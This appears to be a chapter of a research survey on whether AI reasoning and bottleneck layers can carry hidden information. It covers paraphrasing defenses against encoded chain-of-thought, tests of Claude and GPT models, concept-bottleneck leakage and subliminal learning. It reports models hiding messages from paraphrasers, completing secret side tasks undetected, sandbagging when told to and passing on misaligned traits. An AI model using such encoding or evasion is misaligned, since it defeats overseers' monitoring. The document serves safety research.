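They first needed a measure of how much a text hides. They compare two readers of the same reasoning: the model that wrote it, and a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. For each reader, they measure how much the text improves its accuracy on a task. The hidden share is then

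1 − (outsider's improvement / writer's improvement)

The hidden share compares how much a model's reasoning improves its own accuracy with how much it improves another model's. It is 0 if both models benefit equally and 1 if only the writer benefits. In one test, a model had learned to track coin flips using private code words. Its reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of a model that knew half the code by 37 points, so the hidden share was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. For a model that knew none of the code, it was 0.92.

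A paraphraser can lower the hidden share by making the text less useful to the writer or, as Anwar and colleagues wanted, more useful to the outsider. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a reward for lowering the hidden share and a penalty whenever the writer's answer changed. Its rewrites almost eliminated the hidden share while remaining just as useful to the writer. A paraphraser trained without that reward did not achieve this.

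This method could avoid the trade-off between safety and accuracy, because the writer keeps the information and a monitor can now read it too. But the experiment used a task with two possible outcomes and a very small code. Training also requires questions with known answers, a fixed copy of the writer and a suitable outsider. If the questions are unrelated to what the model is hiding, the measure won't detect it. Neither this study nor the one by von Recum and colleagues measured surviving bits per kilobyte, so the 3-bit figure is still based on models from 2023.

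### Paraphrasing during training or only in use

Developers can use a paraphraser while they train the strong model or start only once the model is in use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes both options. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and Schulz's relies on monitors being able to read any reasoning that a dangerous action would need.

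Paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training could help keep it readable. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the model's language drift until people can't follow it. If a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning throughout training, it will garble any text it can't interpret, and the model will get more answers wrong. Training then pushes the model back towards language the paraphraser can interpret.

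The drawback is that the model can adapt to the paraphraser. Training will reward any way of hiding information that survives rewriting and leads to more correct answers. Schulz cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models learned to pass hidden messages despite a paraphraser, after enough training aimed at getting past it.

The 3-bit figure may not hold when the strong model and the paraphraser are trained together. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after the strong model was finished, so they excluded schemes that exploit the weaknesses of one particular paraphraser. Training the two together gives the strong model many chances to find such weaknesses.

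If the paraphraser is added only at deployment, the model has had no chance to adapt to it. Developers can also compare performance with and without paraphrasing. Schulz argues that if performance stays the same, this gives some confidence that the model isn't relying on hidden reasoning. However, nothing has discouraged drift or hidden reasoning during training, so the model may already depend on them. The model is also not used to continuing from text it didn't write, which may be why the reasoning models in von Recum and colleagues' tests lost accuracy.

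If a model develops hidden reasoning without a paraphraser, Schulz suggests training it with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards. A code that survives the first might not survive the second, but only if the two leave different kinds of code intact. If both preserve the meaning, neither will remove a code carried by the choice of content.

Another proposal splits the strong model's work between two models. One writes the reasoning, a paraphraser rewrites it, and the other reads the rewrite and gives the answer. Training changes these two models but not the paraphraser. Because different models write and read the reasoning, a hidden code would be useful only if both learned it and it survived the paraphrasing.

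All these options may reduce training efficiency or performance, a loss Schulz calls a "monitorability tax". The tax applies to every training example if a company paraphrases during training, or to every request if it paraphrases only in use. Few of the proposed training techniques have been tested.

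## Paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning

Before paraphrasing every request, developers can use a paraphraser to test whether a model hides anything in its wording. If it doesn't, paraphrasing them all would waste time and money.

The simplest test is to compare a model's accuracy with and without paraphrasing, but a change of style or format can lower accuracy even when no reasoning was hidden. Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 study of paraphrasing, found in exploratory runs without paraphrasing that asking a Claude model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%.

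In 2025, Roger avoided this problem by training a model to write in the paraphrased style. The test uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the later training that teaches it to reason at length. It has four steps:

1. Researchers collect the reasoning that a finished model wrote while solving problems.
2. A paraphraser rewrites each text.
3. The researchers train one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
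4. Both copies solve new problems, each writing its own reasoning in the style it has learned.

Suppose the finished model stores an intermediate result in its choice between two page layouts and uses it later. A copy trained on the original reasoning can learn to do the same. The paraphraser changes the layouts without regard to the stored result, so a copy trained on the paraphrases has no pattern to learn and should solve fewer problems. If the second copy does clearly worse than the first, the original text may have carried information beyond its meaning.

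### Roger's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger used 10,000 texts in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the right answer to a maths problem. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them. Roger instructed it to follow standard formatting rules so that leftover patterns would be less likely. He also told it to use common formats so that the paraphrases would be no harder to learn from than the originals.

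The two copies then solved problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with almost equal accuracy over 1,500 samples. A test of this size could still miss a small effect, because chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 percentage points if both copies had a true accuracy of 80%.

Roger also trained copies on other versions of the text:

| Training text | Accuracy compared with training on the originals |
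|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Almost the same |
| Paraphrases written in separate chunks, with a less consistent style | Slightly lower |
| 5% of words deleted at random (weaker base model) | Slightly lower |
| 20% of words deleted at random (weaker base model) | Much lower |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 before the answer | Much lower |
| No reasoning | Much lower |

The last two rows show that the copies needed real reasoning to solve these problems, so the test had something to detect. The effect of deleting words is harder to interpret, because deletion would disrupt a fragile code but also makes ordinary reasoning harder to learn. Deleting words did about as much damage to paraphrases as to originals.

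Roger repeated the main comparison with four weaker base models. All scored much lower than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, but using paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

The paraphrases were not very thorough. In the published examples, the paraphraser changed the sentences around the equations but copied most of the equations, so a pattern in the choice or order of calculations would have survived. The paraphraser also introduced errors by overstating mild doubts. In one example, the original text contained the correct value followed by a proposal to double-check it. The paraphraser replaced the proposal with a statement that the value was wrong, then kept the same check. The second copy learned from texts like these and still did about as well as the first.

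### Later tests at Anthropic

Anthropic has since made the test part of its safety checks before releasing a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a version with 11,000 maths texts, all from the stage of training that rewards correct answers. The researchers cut the visible replies down to the final answers, so that explanations there could not pass on what the paraphraser had removed. Claude Sonnet 4 did the paraphrasing, with new instructions that made it copy long passages of the original less often than Roger's paraphraser had.

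The two copies scored very similarly on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, with 16 attempts per question. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning on maths tasks. But the competition has only 30 questions a year, so each copy made 480 attempts. If both copies had a true accuracy of 80%, chance could produce a gap of up to about 5 percentage points.

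In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same result for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 texts, the same paraphraser and an internal maths benchmark. For both models, the texts came from a version still in training, because the test takes a lot of resources. Most of the reward-based training was already complete, and Anthropic expects hidden reasoning to develop gradually if it develops at all.

The test may matter more for later models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

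### Two explanations for equal scores

Anwar and colleagues object that equal scores don't show that a model hides nothing. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Some hidden codes survive paraphrasing.
2. If a code survives, both the originals and the paraphrases contain it.
3. Both copies can then learn the code, so neither has an advantage.
4. If there was never a code, neither copy has an advantage either.

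Therefore, equal scores fit both a model with no code and a model whose code survives paraphrasing.

The experiment by Mathew and colleagues, among others, supports the first premise, and the second follows from the first. The third is less certain, because a base model may be unable to learn a subtle code from about 10,000 texts. But the scores would be equal in that case too, since a copy that can't learn the code gains nothing from the originals. Anwar and colleagues raise this as a separate problem.

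The objection matters more if such a code is likely to develop. Mathew and colleagues trained their models against a paraphraser, but a model that has never encountered one has no incentive to develop a code that survives paraphrasing. Anthropic also tried not to reward or penalise Opus 4.6 for what it wrote in its reasoning, although a technical error broke this rule in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Paraphrasing would probably have damaged any code in Opus 4.6's punctuation or choice of synonyms, but not one in its choice of examples or calculations.

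The choice of paraphraser is another possible weakness. Both of Anthropic's system card tests used one Claude model to paraphrase another's reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, other models based on GPT-4.1 recovered more from the text than models based on GPT-5, perhaps because they shared tendencies with the model that wrote it. A related paraphraser might also recognise a code and preserve it. Repeating the test with another company's model would help rule this out.

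### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues instead calculate the hidden share of the original reasoning, which is 1 minus the ratio of the outsider's improvement to the writer's. This requires no retraining, but the writer and the outsider must both answer immediately, without writing reasoning of their own.

Suppose both models answer 100 questions under four conditions:

| Text provided | Writer's correct answers | Outsider's correct answers | Hidden share |
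|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | – |
| Original reasoning | 90 | 70 | 1 − 30/50 = 0.4 |
| Paraphrase that removes the code | 70 | 70 | 1 − 30/30 = 0 |
| Paraphrase that keeps the code | 90 | 70 | 1 − 30/50 = 0.4 |

In the last row, the code survives paraphrasing. The retraining test would probably give equal scores here, but comparing the readers still reveals the code, because the outsider can't use it in either version.

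The outsider has to be well matched to the writer. A weaker outsider might get 20 answers right without the text and 70 with it. This gain of 50 would match the writer's, so the hidden share would be 0 even though the code was still there. Anwar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they enciphered part of a model's reasoning before showing it to an outsider. With an outsider identical to the writer, the hidden share rose smoothly from 0 for plain text to 1 when every word was in cipher. With a much smaller outsider, it was negative when only a few words were in cipher, because the smaller model had more room to improve with the text.

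An outsider can also be too weak to follow reasoning that hides nothing, which would make the estimate of the hidden share too high. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several outsiders, since a gap that remains with the most capable ones is better evidence of a code. This comparison may be difficult for a company's strongest model, because there may be no trusted model of equal ability.

The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, the cipher changed words but not numbers, so the outsider could still solve the problems from the numbers, and the hidden share for predicting answers stayed near zero. But when the task was to detect whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, the hidden share rose sharply as the cipher changed more words. An auditor who tested only the maths would have missed this. The same concern applies to Anthropic's tests, which all used maths.

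A model could also try to hide a code by deliberately doing badly when it reads its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly. Ignoring the text completely would look suspicious, so the model would have to do about as well as an outsider, and the auditor can keep the outsider's identity secret. Their measure would still miss a code that affects behaviour only after the test.

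Researchers have so far tried the measure only on codes that they created or trained into models. Anthropic has used the retraining test on its leading models, but has not published a trial of it on a model known to hide reasoning. Such a trial would show how large a code has to be before the second copy's score falls.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra

When Anwar and colleagues published their work, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported tests for hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had seen no evidence of such reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. The test behind that statement measures whether Astra can hide reasoning when told to, and involves no paraphrasing or retraining.

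OpenAI gave Astra a software task and also asked it to solve an unrelated maths problem without a monitor noticing. The monitor did not see this second request. The researchers chose problems for which Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, so it was unlikely to solve them without writing anything down.

Neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the problems undetected. Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved those, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide the kind of complex reasoning it would need to write down.

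This approach avoids the objection to paraphrasing because it doesn't rely on a paraphraser to remove anything. It also directly tests whether a model can hide reasoning, whereas Anthropic's tests measure a habit of hiding it that training may have produced. A model that can't hide reasoning when asked to is unlikely to do so unasked.

But a failed attempt shows only that Astra didn't succeed with these instructions. OpenAI doesn't report training Astra to hide its reasoning, and models can learn codes in training that they couldn't invent on request. The monitor's task was also easier than usual because it had instructions to look for irrelevant maths. Astra may not have tried its hardest, either. In other tests in the same system card, it deliberately underperformed when told to, and monitors rarely noticed if it was also told to avoid detection. There is no evidence that it deliberately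 underperformed in the maths test.

### What a positive or null result can show

If the copy trained on paraphrases does clearly worse, the paraphraser removed something useful, though not necessarily a code. It may have left out legitimate steps or written in a style that is harder to learn. Roger's chunked paraphrases, which had a less consistent style, led to slightly lower accuracy than the main set. Researchers could check the paraphrases for missing steps and repeat the test with a different paraphraser. They could also show the original text to an outsider. If the outsider benefits as much as the writer, the paraphraser is the more likely cause of the worse performance.

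A model may also use private shorthand for reasons other than concealment. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a compressed style and uses phrases with unclear meanings more often than earlier models. A paraphraser that misread such phrases would lower the second copy's score. The lower score would still be a useful warning, since a monitor might misread them too.

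Equal scores support the narrower conclusion that whatever the paraphraser removed added little to accuracy on the problems tested. This is good evidence against a large, fragile code in a model's mathematical reasoning, but weak evidence about other subjects or about codes that a paraphraser preserves. It also doesn't prove that the original model never used a code. Roger points out that hidden reasoning might help a model learn during training even if a copy can later do without it.

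Anthropic warns in its report on Mythos Preview that a model can also pass the paraphrasing test and still leave important things out of its reasoning. In a separate test, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task undetected in about 4–5% of runs. It did better than earlier models because its reasoning kept to the main task. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 mentioned such side tasks in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor.

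Written reasoning can be irrelevant to the answer. During training, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned to one answer and then gave another on about 1% of science and maths questions. Anthropic thinks it had most likely recognised the question and remembered the correct answer. In another case, OpenAI instructed Astra to think about something else while answering a factual question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the right answer. Paraphrasing that description would not change the answer, because the answer did not depend on it.

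## Concept layers and translated images that carry hidden detail

Ordinary training can put unreadable information into a readable bottleneck even when nobody wants it there. An early example came from CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, learned to turn photographs into maps, and another, G, learned to do the reverse.

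When the researchers put a new photograph through F and then G, the result was nearly identical to the original. It even reproduced the pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map in between showed the roof as solid grey. They saw this with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other collections of images.

### The training goal that rewarded hiding

CycleGAN's training had two goals. The translated images had to look like real maps or photographs, which two further networks judged. A round trip also had to return the original image, and the training enforced this with a penalty called the cyclic consistency loss:

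‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars measure how much two images differ. The developers hoped this penalty would make F produce a map that matched the photograph's roads and buildings.

But many photographs fit the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. The visible map therefore can't contain enough information to restore the photograph. The image file has room for the missing detail. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 brightness values. F could hide 196,608 extra bits in the map by either raising each value by one level out of 256 or leaving it alone, and the map would look the same to a person.

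Chu and colleagues found the hidden signal in several ways. Amplifying the contrast revealed a fine pattern in apparently blank areas of the generated maps, which a real map lacked. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels, too faint to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth changes across larger areas had little effect, even though the part of the map that people can read consists of such areas.

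They also edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. G also adapted to the signal during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

Compressing a map with JPEG is roughly like paraphrasing text, because both keep what a person would notice and disturb the rest. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) applied the same idea during training by adding noise to each translated image before the original was reconstructed from it. Noise about as strong as the hidden signal makes the signal unreliable, so using it does little to improve the reconstruction.

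### Named concepts between input and answer

Concept bottleneck models have a readable middle layer by design. In the version studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a first stage takes a picture and predicts a value for each of several named concepts, such as "black wing". A second stage receives only those values and predicts the answer, such as the species of bird. The training data must therefore include the correct value of each concept as well as the correct answer.

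The researchers compared three ways of training the two stages:

1. In independent training, the first stage learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. They meet only when the finished model is in use.
2. In sequential training, the first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the first stage's predictions.
3. In joint training, both stages learn together, and the training minimises the answer's error plus λ times the concepts' error. A small λ gives priority to the answer.

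One test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts. The other used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the right grade, so lower is better.

| Model | Bird species correct | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 76.0% | 0.435 |
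| Sequential training | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint training | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Same narrow layer, no concepts | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| No bottleneck | 82.7% | 0.443 |

Narrowing the layer to 112 values barely reduced accuracy on the birds. Accuracy fell when those values had to match the concepts, though joint training avoided most of the loss. On the X-rays, the concepts slightly improved the grading, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard one. When the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds, the concept models recognised 50% to 52% of them and the standard model recognised 37%.

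The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and get a new answer. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the recorded ones. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set very low, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The corrections should have helped if each value had represented only the concept it was named for.

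### How 0.7 and 0.9 can carry a second meaning

The corrections can fail because the first stage usually passes on an estimated probability that the concept is present, from 0 to 1, instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wing". Both birds have black wings, so the true value is always 1 and can't distinguish them. But the first stage can send 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for ravens, and the second stage can learn to answer "crow" above 0.8 and "raven" below it. It would then be right every time, even though a person would read both numbers as "probably black".

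Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer y that the number ĉ adds to the yes/no value c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. If crows and ravens are equally common, knowing only that the wing is black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and knowing the number leaves none, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

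Joint training rewards this code. The usual penalty for giving a true concept a probability of p is −ln p, which is 0.11 for 0.9 and 0.36 for 0.7. Sending 0.7 instead of 0.9 therefore adds about 0.25 × λ to the total penalty for each raven. Guessing between two species adds ln 2, or 0.69, and the code can remove nearly all of that. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the code removes more than 200 times as much penalty as it adds.

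The code is also why a correction can do harm. If a person sees a black-wing value of 0.7 for a raven, confirms that the wing is black and sets the value to 1, the model changes its answer to "crow".

### Experiments that found leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with a single concept each. The joint models made far fewer errors than would be possible using only the concept's true value, so they were clearly passing on other information. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the true value allowed, which suggested that training the first stage separately would prevent this.

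Later that year, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reported leakage in a sequential model too. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. The second stage should then have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

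The first stage was not trained to help distinguish odd numbers from even ones, but its probabilities still depended on how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5. That resemblance differs between, say, a 9 and a 0, and the second stage learned to use those differences.

In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing only two of the facts allows at most 75% accuracy, because the third decides the answer when those two differ. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time at low settings of λ because it had mixed information about the missing fact into both named concepts. Adding a spare value with no assigned meaning did not fix this, because the missing fact didn't reliably move there.

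Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the bird experiment and counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once.

| Values passed on | Training | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Numbers | Sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Numbers | Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
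| Numbers | Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Numbers | Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes/no | Independent | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes/no, allowing for links between concepts | Independent | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the model almost never predicted all 112 of a bird's concepts correctly, which is a strict test, yet it named the right species 82.1% of the time. With the same λ, Koh and colleagues' joint model got only 3.1% of individual concepts wrong, but that is still three or four mistakes per bird on average.

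The two rows above that one are more worrying for anyone who judges a model by its concept accuracy. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by 7 points but left concept accuracy unchanged, so a reviewer who compared the concepts with the truth would rate both models the same. The leakage did show up when the researchers corrected the concepts. The sequential and joint models that passed on numbers became less accurate as more concepts were corrected, and they still named some species wrongly when every concept was right.

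### What yes/no values cost

The obvious remedy is to restrict the first stage to sending 0 or 1. The crow and the raven then produce the same value, so the second stage cannot distinguish them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this restriction "an ad-hoc Information Bottleneck", since a model that passes on unrestricted numbers has almost no bottleneck.

In the bird test, accuracy with yes/no values was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of the most accurate joint model. Some of that gap came from predicting each concept separately, which ignores that some concepts exclude each other. When Havasi and colleagues let the prediction of each concept depend on the earlier ones, the gap shrank to 1 point. That version took about five times as long to train as the models that passed numbers to the second stage. The yes/no models also had a larger second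 stage, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of yes/no values alone.

Accuracy falls much further if the list of concepts leaves out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independently trained model got only 47.6% of the species right with 22 bird concepts instead of 112. To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side-channel of up to 100 unnamed yes/no values. This restored the accuracy without spoiling the named concepts, and corrections still worked. A user who needs a full explanation can switch the side-channel off and accept a less accurate answer.

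They also proposed a score for how complete a list of concepts is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information that the concepts c give about the answer, and the denominator is the information that c and the picture x give together. A score of 1 means the picture adds no information beyond the concepts, so the model doesn't need leakage or a side-channel.

Restricting concepts to yes/no values doesn't by itself prevent leakage. Naming one of 200 species takes less than 8 bits, while 112 yes/no values can carry 112 bits. If developers trained both stages together, the layer would have ample room to encode extra information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that yes/no models can leak through concepts that are irrelevant to the task.

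Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much even meaningless values can convey. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random, called each division a "concept", and tested how well the results predicted whether a digit was even:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes/no values | Accuracy with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time. A hundred random yes/no values raised accuracy to 78.3%, and the numbers came much closer to the 99% that a network achieved with the whole image. A long list of concepts can therefore predict the answer well even if the concepts explain nothing about it.

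### Measuring leakage

Leakage usually leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it, so ordinary tests don't detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise whether a person is male and uses the concept "young" to pass on the name of a basketball team. The paper's leakage score compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the answer, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. The score is 0 if the learned concepts are never more useful than the true ones, and approaches 1 as the learned concepts carry more information they shouldn't.

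*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two other measures of leakage to four designs: how much extra information a predicted concept gives about the answer, and how much extra information two predicted concepts give about each other. A plain concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on the first and 0.012 on the second. A design that represents each concept by a range of possibilities instead of one number scored about two times as high on the first (0.108) and three times as high on the second (0.041). Another design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence of safety if the model can predict the answer without using the concept layer.

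A test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) detects such failures more directly. The researchers shuffled the concept labels before training, so the labels no longer described the images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, or 1% on a task with 100 kinds of object. Models with yes/no values stayed at or near chance, and one other design reached 5%. A "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from a language model instead of from human labels, stayed almost as accurate as before. When the researchers instead gave this model the correct value of every concept, its accuracy dropped sharply, while the other models improved.

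### Whether some leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. The paper's main example adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 bird concepts and trains the model with an extra penalty equal to the error in its answer when every concept is set to its true value. This penalty rewards the second stage for using the named concepts properly.

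The model got 73.3% of the species right, compared with 47.6% for the independent model, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections improved it too. The researchers also listed the five values that counted most towards the answer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those of the independent model, close to the 4.5 that two independent models shared. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 matched.

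This is good evidence that leakage need not stop people from correcting a model, but weaker support for using such a model where the bottleneck is a safety measure. The 500 unnamed numbers also affect the answer, and nobody can say what they contain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions anyway. An incomplete list does limit the explanation, but a reviewer of the independent model at least knows that only the 22 named values were meant to reach the answer. The paper also accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but sets that concern aside because it applies to neural networks in general.

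### Concept layers in language models

Researchers have since built concept layers into language models. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), each unit in the layer stands for a concept, and setting the unit for "sport" to a high value makes the model write about sport. The layer recognised concepts in a prompt almost as well (within 1%) as a version of Llama 3 8B trained only for that task. *Concept Layers* (2025) notes that this design relies on another language model to supply the concepts and puts the bottleneck at the last layer. A reader of the layer therefore sees the result of the model's computation but not the steps before it.

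Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a larger attempt, a model the company trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs states that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that such models become more capable and easier to interpret as they grow, which would contradict the usual assumption that making a model interpretable makes it less capable.

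The layer in these models is not narrow, however. It splits the model's internal state h into a contribution from known concepts (k̂), a contribution from a much larger set of unknown ones (û), and a correction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines the correction as

ε = h − k̂ − û

The three parts therefore add up to exactly h, so the layer as a whole discards nothing. Training sometimes leaves out the correction, which should make the model depend on it less. Guide Labs calls the correction small, but a small signal can still carry a lot of information. In CycleGAN, changes of about three brightness levels were enough to disrupt the hidden detail of a whole photograph. People can use the known concepts to steer and inspect such a model, but these concepts don't limit what else can influence its words.

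### Training the two sides apart

The way developers train a bottleneck affects leakage as much as its width does. Joint training adjusts the sender and the receiver together, so they can develop any code that improves the answer, as happened in CycleGAN. Sequential training removes the pressure on the sender to develop a code, but the receiver can still exploit accidental detail, as in the test with odd and even digits. With independent training, the receiver learns only from true values, so it can't learn a difference in meaning between 0.7 and 0.9.

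The drawback is that the two sides can't adapt to each other's mistakes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy of independently trained yes/no models to this lack of communication during training. The drawback is smaller if people check the concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that corrections generally worked best after independent training. Models that used yes/no values began with more errors than models that used numbers, but the gap closed quickly when people corrected the most useful concepts first.

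Developers face the same choice with typed handoffs between agents. If they rewarded a quarantined model and a privileged model together for completed purchases, a review score of 7 could come to mean something other than "fairly good", and the schema would still accept it. Training the privileged model on scores assigned by people or separate software would keep it from learning such a code. Developers would also have to keep each model's outputs out of the other's training data, because those outputs can carry unintended signals.

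## Traits that pass through filtered training data

Developers often train a model on examples written by another model, because models write examples faster and more cheaply than people do. Researchers call the model that writes the examples the teacher and the model trained on them the student. The examples form a bottleneck between the two, and developers can read every line and delete anything suspicious before training starts.

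In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from examples that have no visible connection to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

The best-known experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a standing instruction that it loves owls. This model was the teacher.
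2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, such as 693, 738, 556.
3. Software threw out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

A control student was trained on numbers from a copy of the model that had no instruction about owls, to reveal any change caused by training on numbers alone.

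*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Preferences for other animals often failed to transfer. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts successful transfer for 7 of 18 animals in the original results it examined.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code or the working for maths problems. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher with a visual preference passed on part of that preference through numerical labels for an unrelated task.

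### Teachers that behave badly

Besides giving a teacher a harmless liking for owls, Cloud and colleagues trained one to be broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully across many subjects. They also removed numbers with negative associations from the training data, but the student still became misaligned. Nature Asia lists the simplicity of traits like the liking for owls among the study's limitations.

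Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured this with ordinary text. As teachers, they used copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained to give harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport. Another model filtered the teachers' answers to ordinary requests, using stricter standards than the final test. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time. The table gives the rates for the students trained on the filtered answers.

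| What the student learned from | Ordinary requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's answers and its probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The student's own answers, with the teacher's probability for each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Ordinary answers can contain slightly bad advice that a filter could miss, so the maths results are better evidence that a trait can pass through data that shows no sign of it. In a further test, the students learned the teacher's probabilities for correct solutions that came with the maths problems and were not written by the teacher. They still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. A developer could not have detected the trait by reading those solutions, because it reached the students through the probabilities.

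The training methods alone probably don't explain the rise. When an aligned teacher used the same methods on misaligned students, their behaviour returned almost to the original level.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Their theorem covers a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, the student's step will not, to a first approximation, move it away from the teacher. This holds whatever the inputs and outputs are.

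If the student's training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument fits on one line:

s · d ≈ η‖J d‖² ≥ 0

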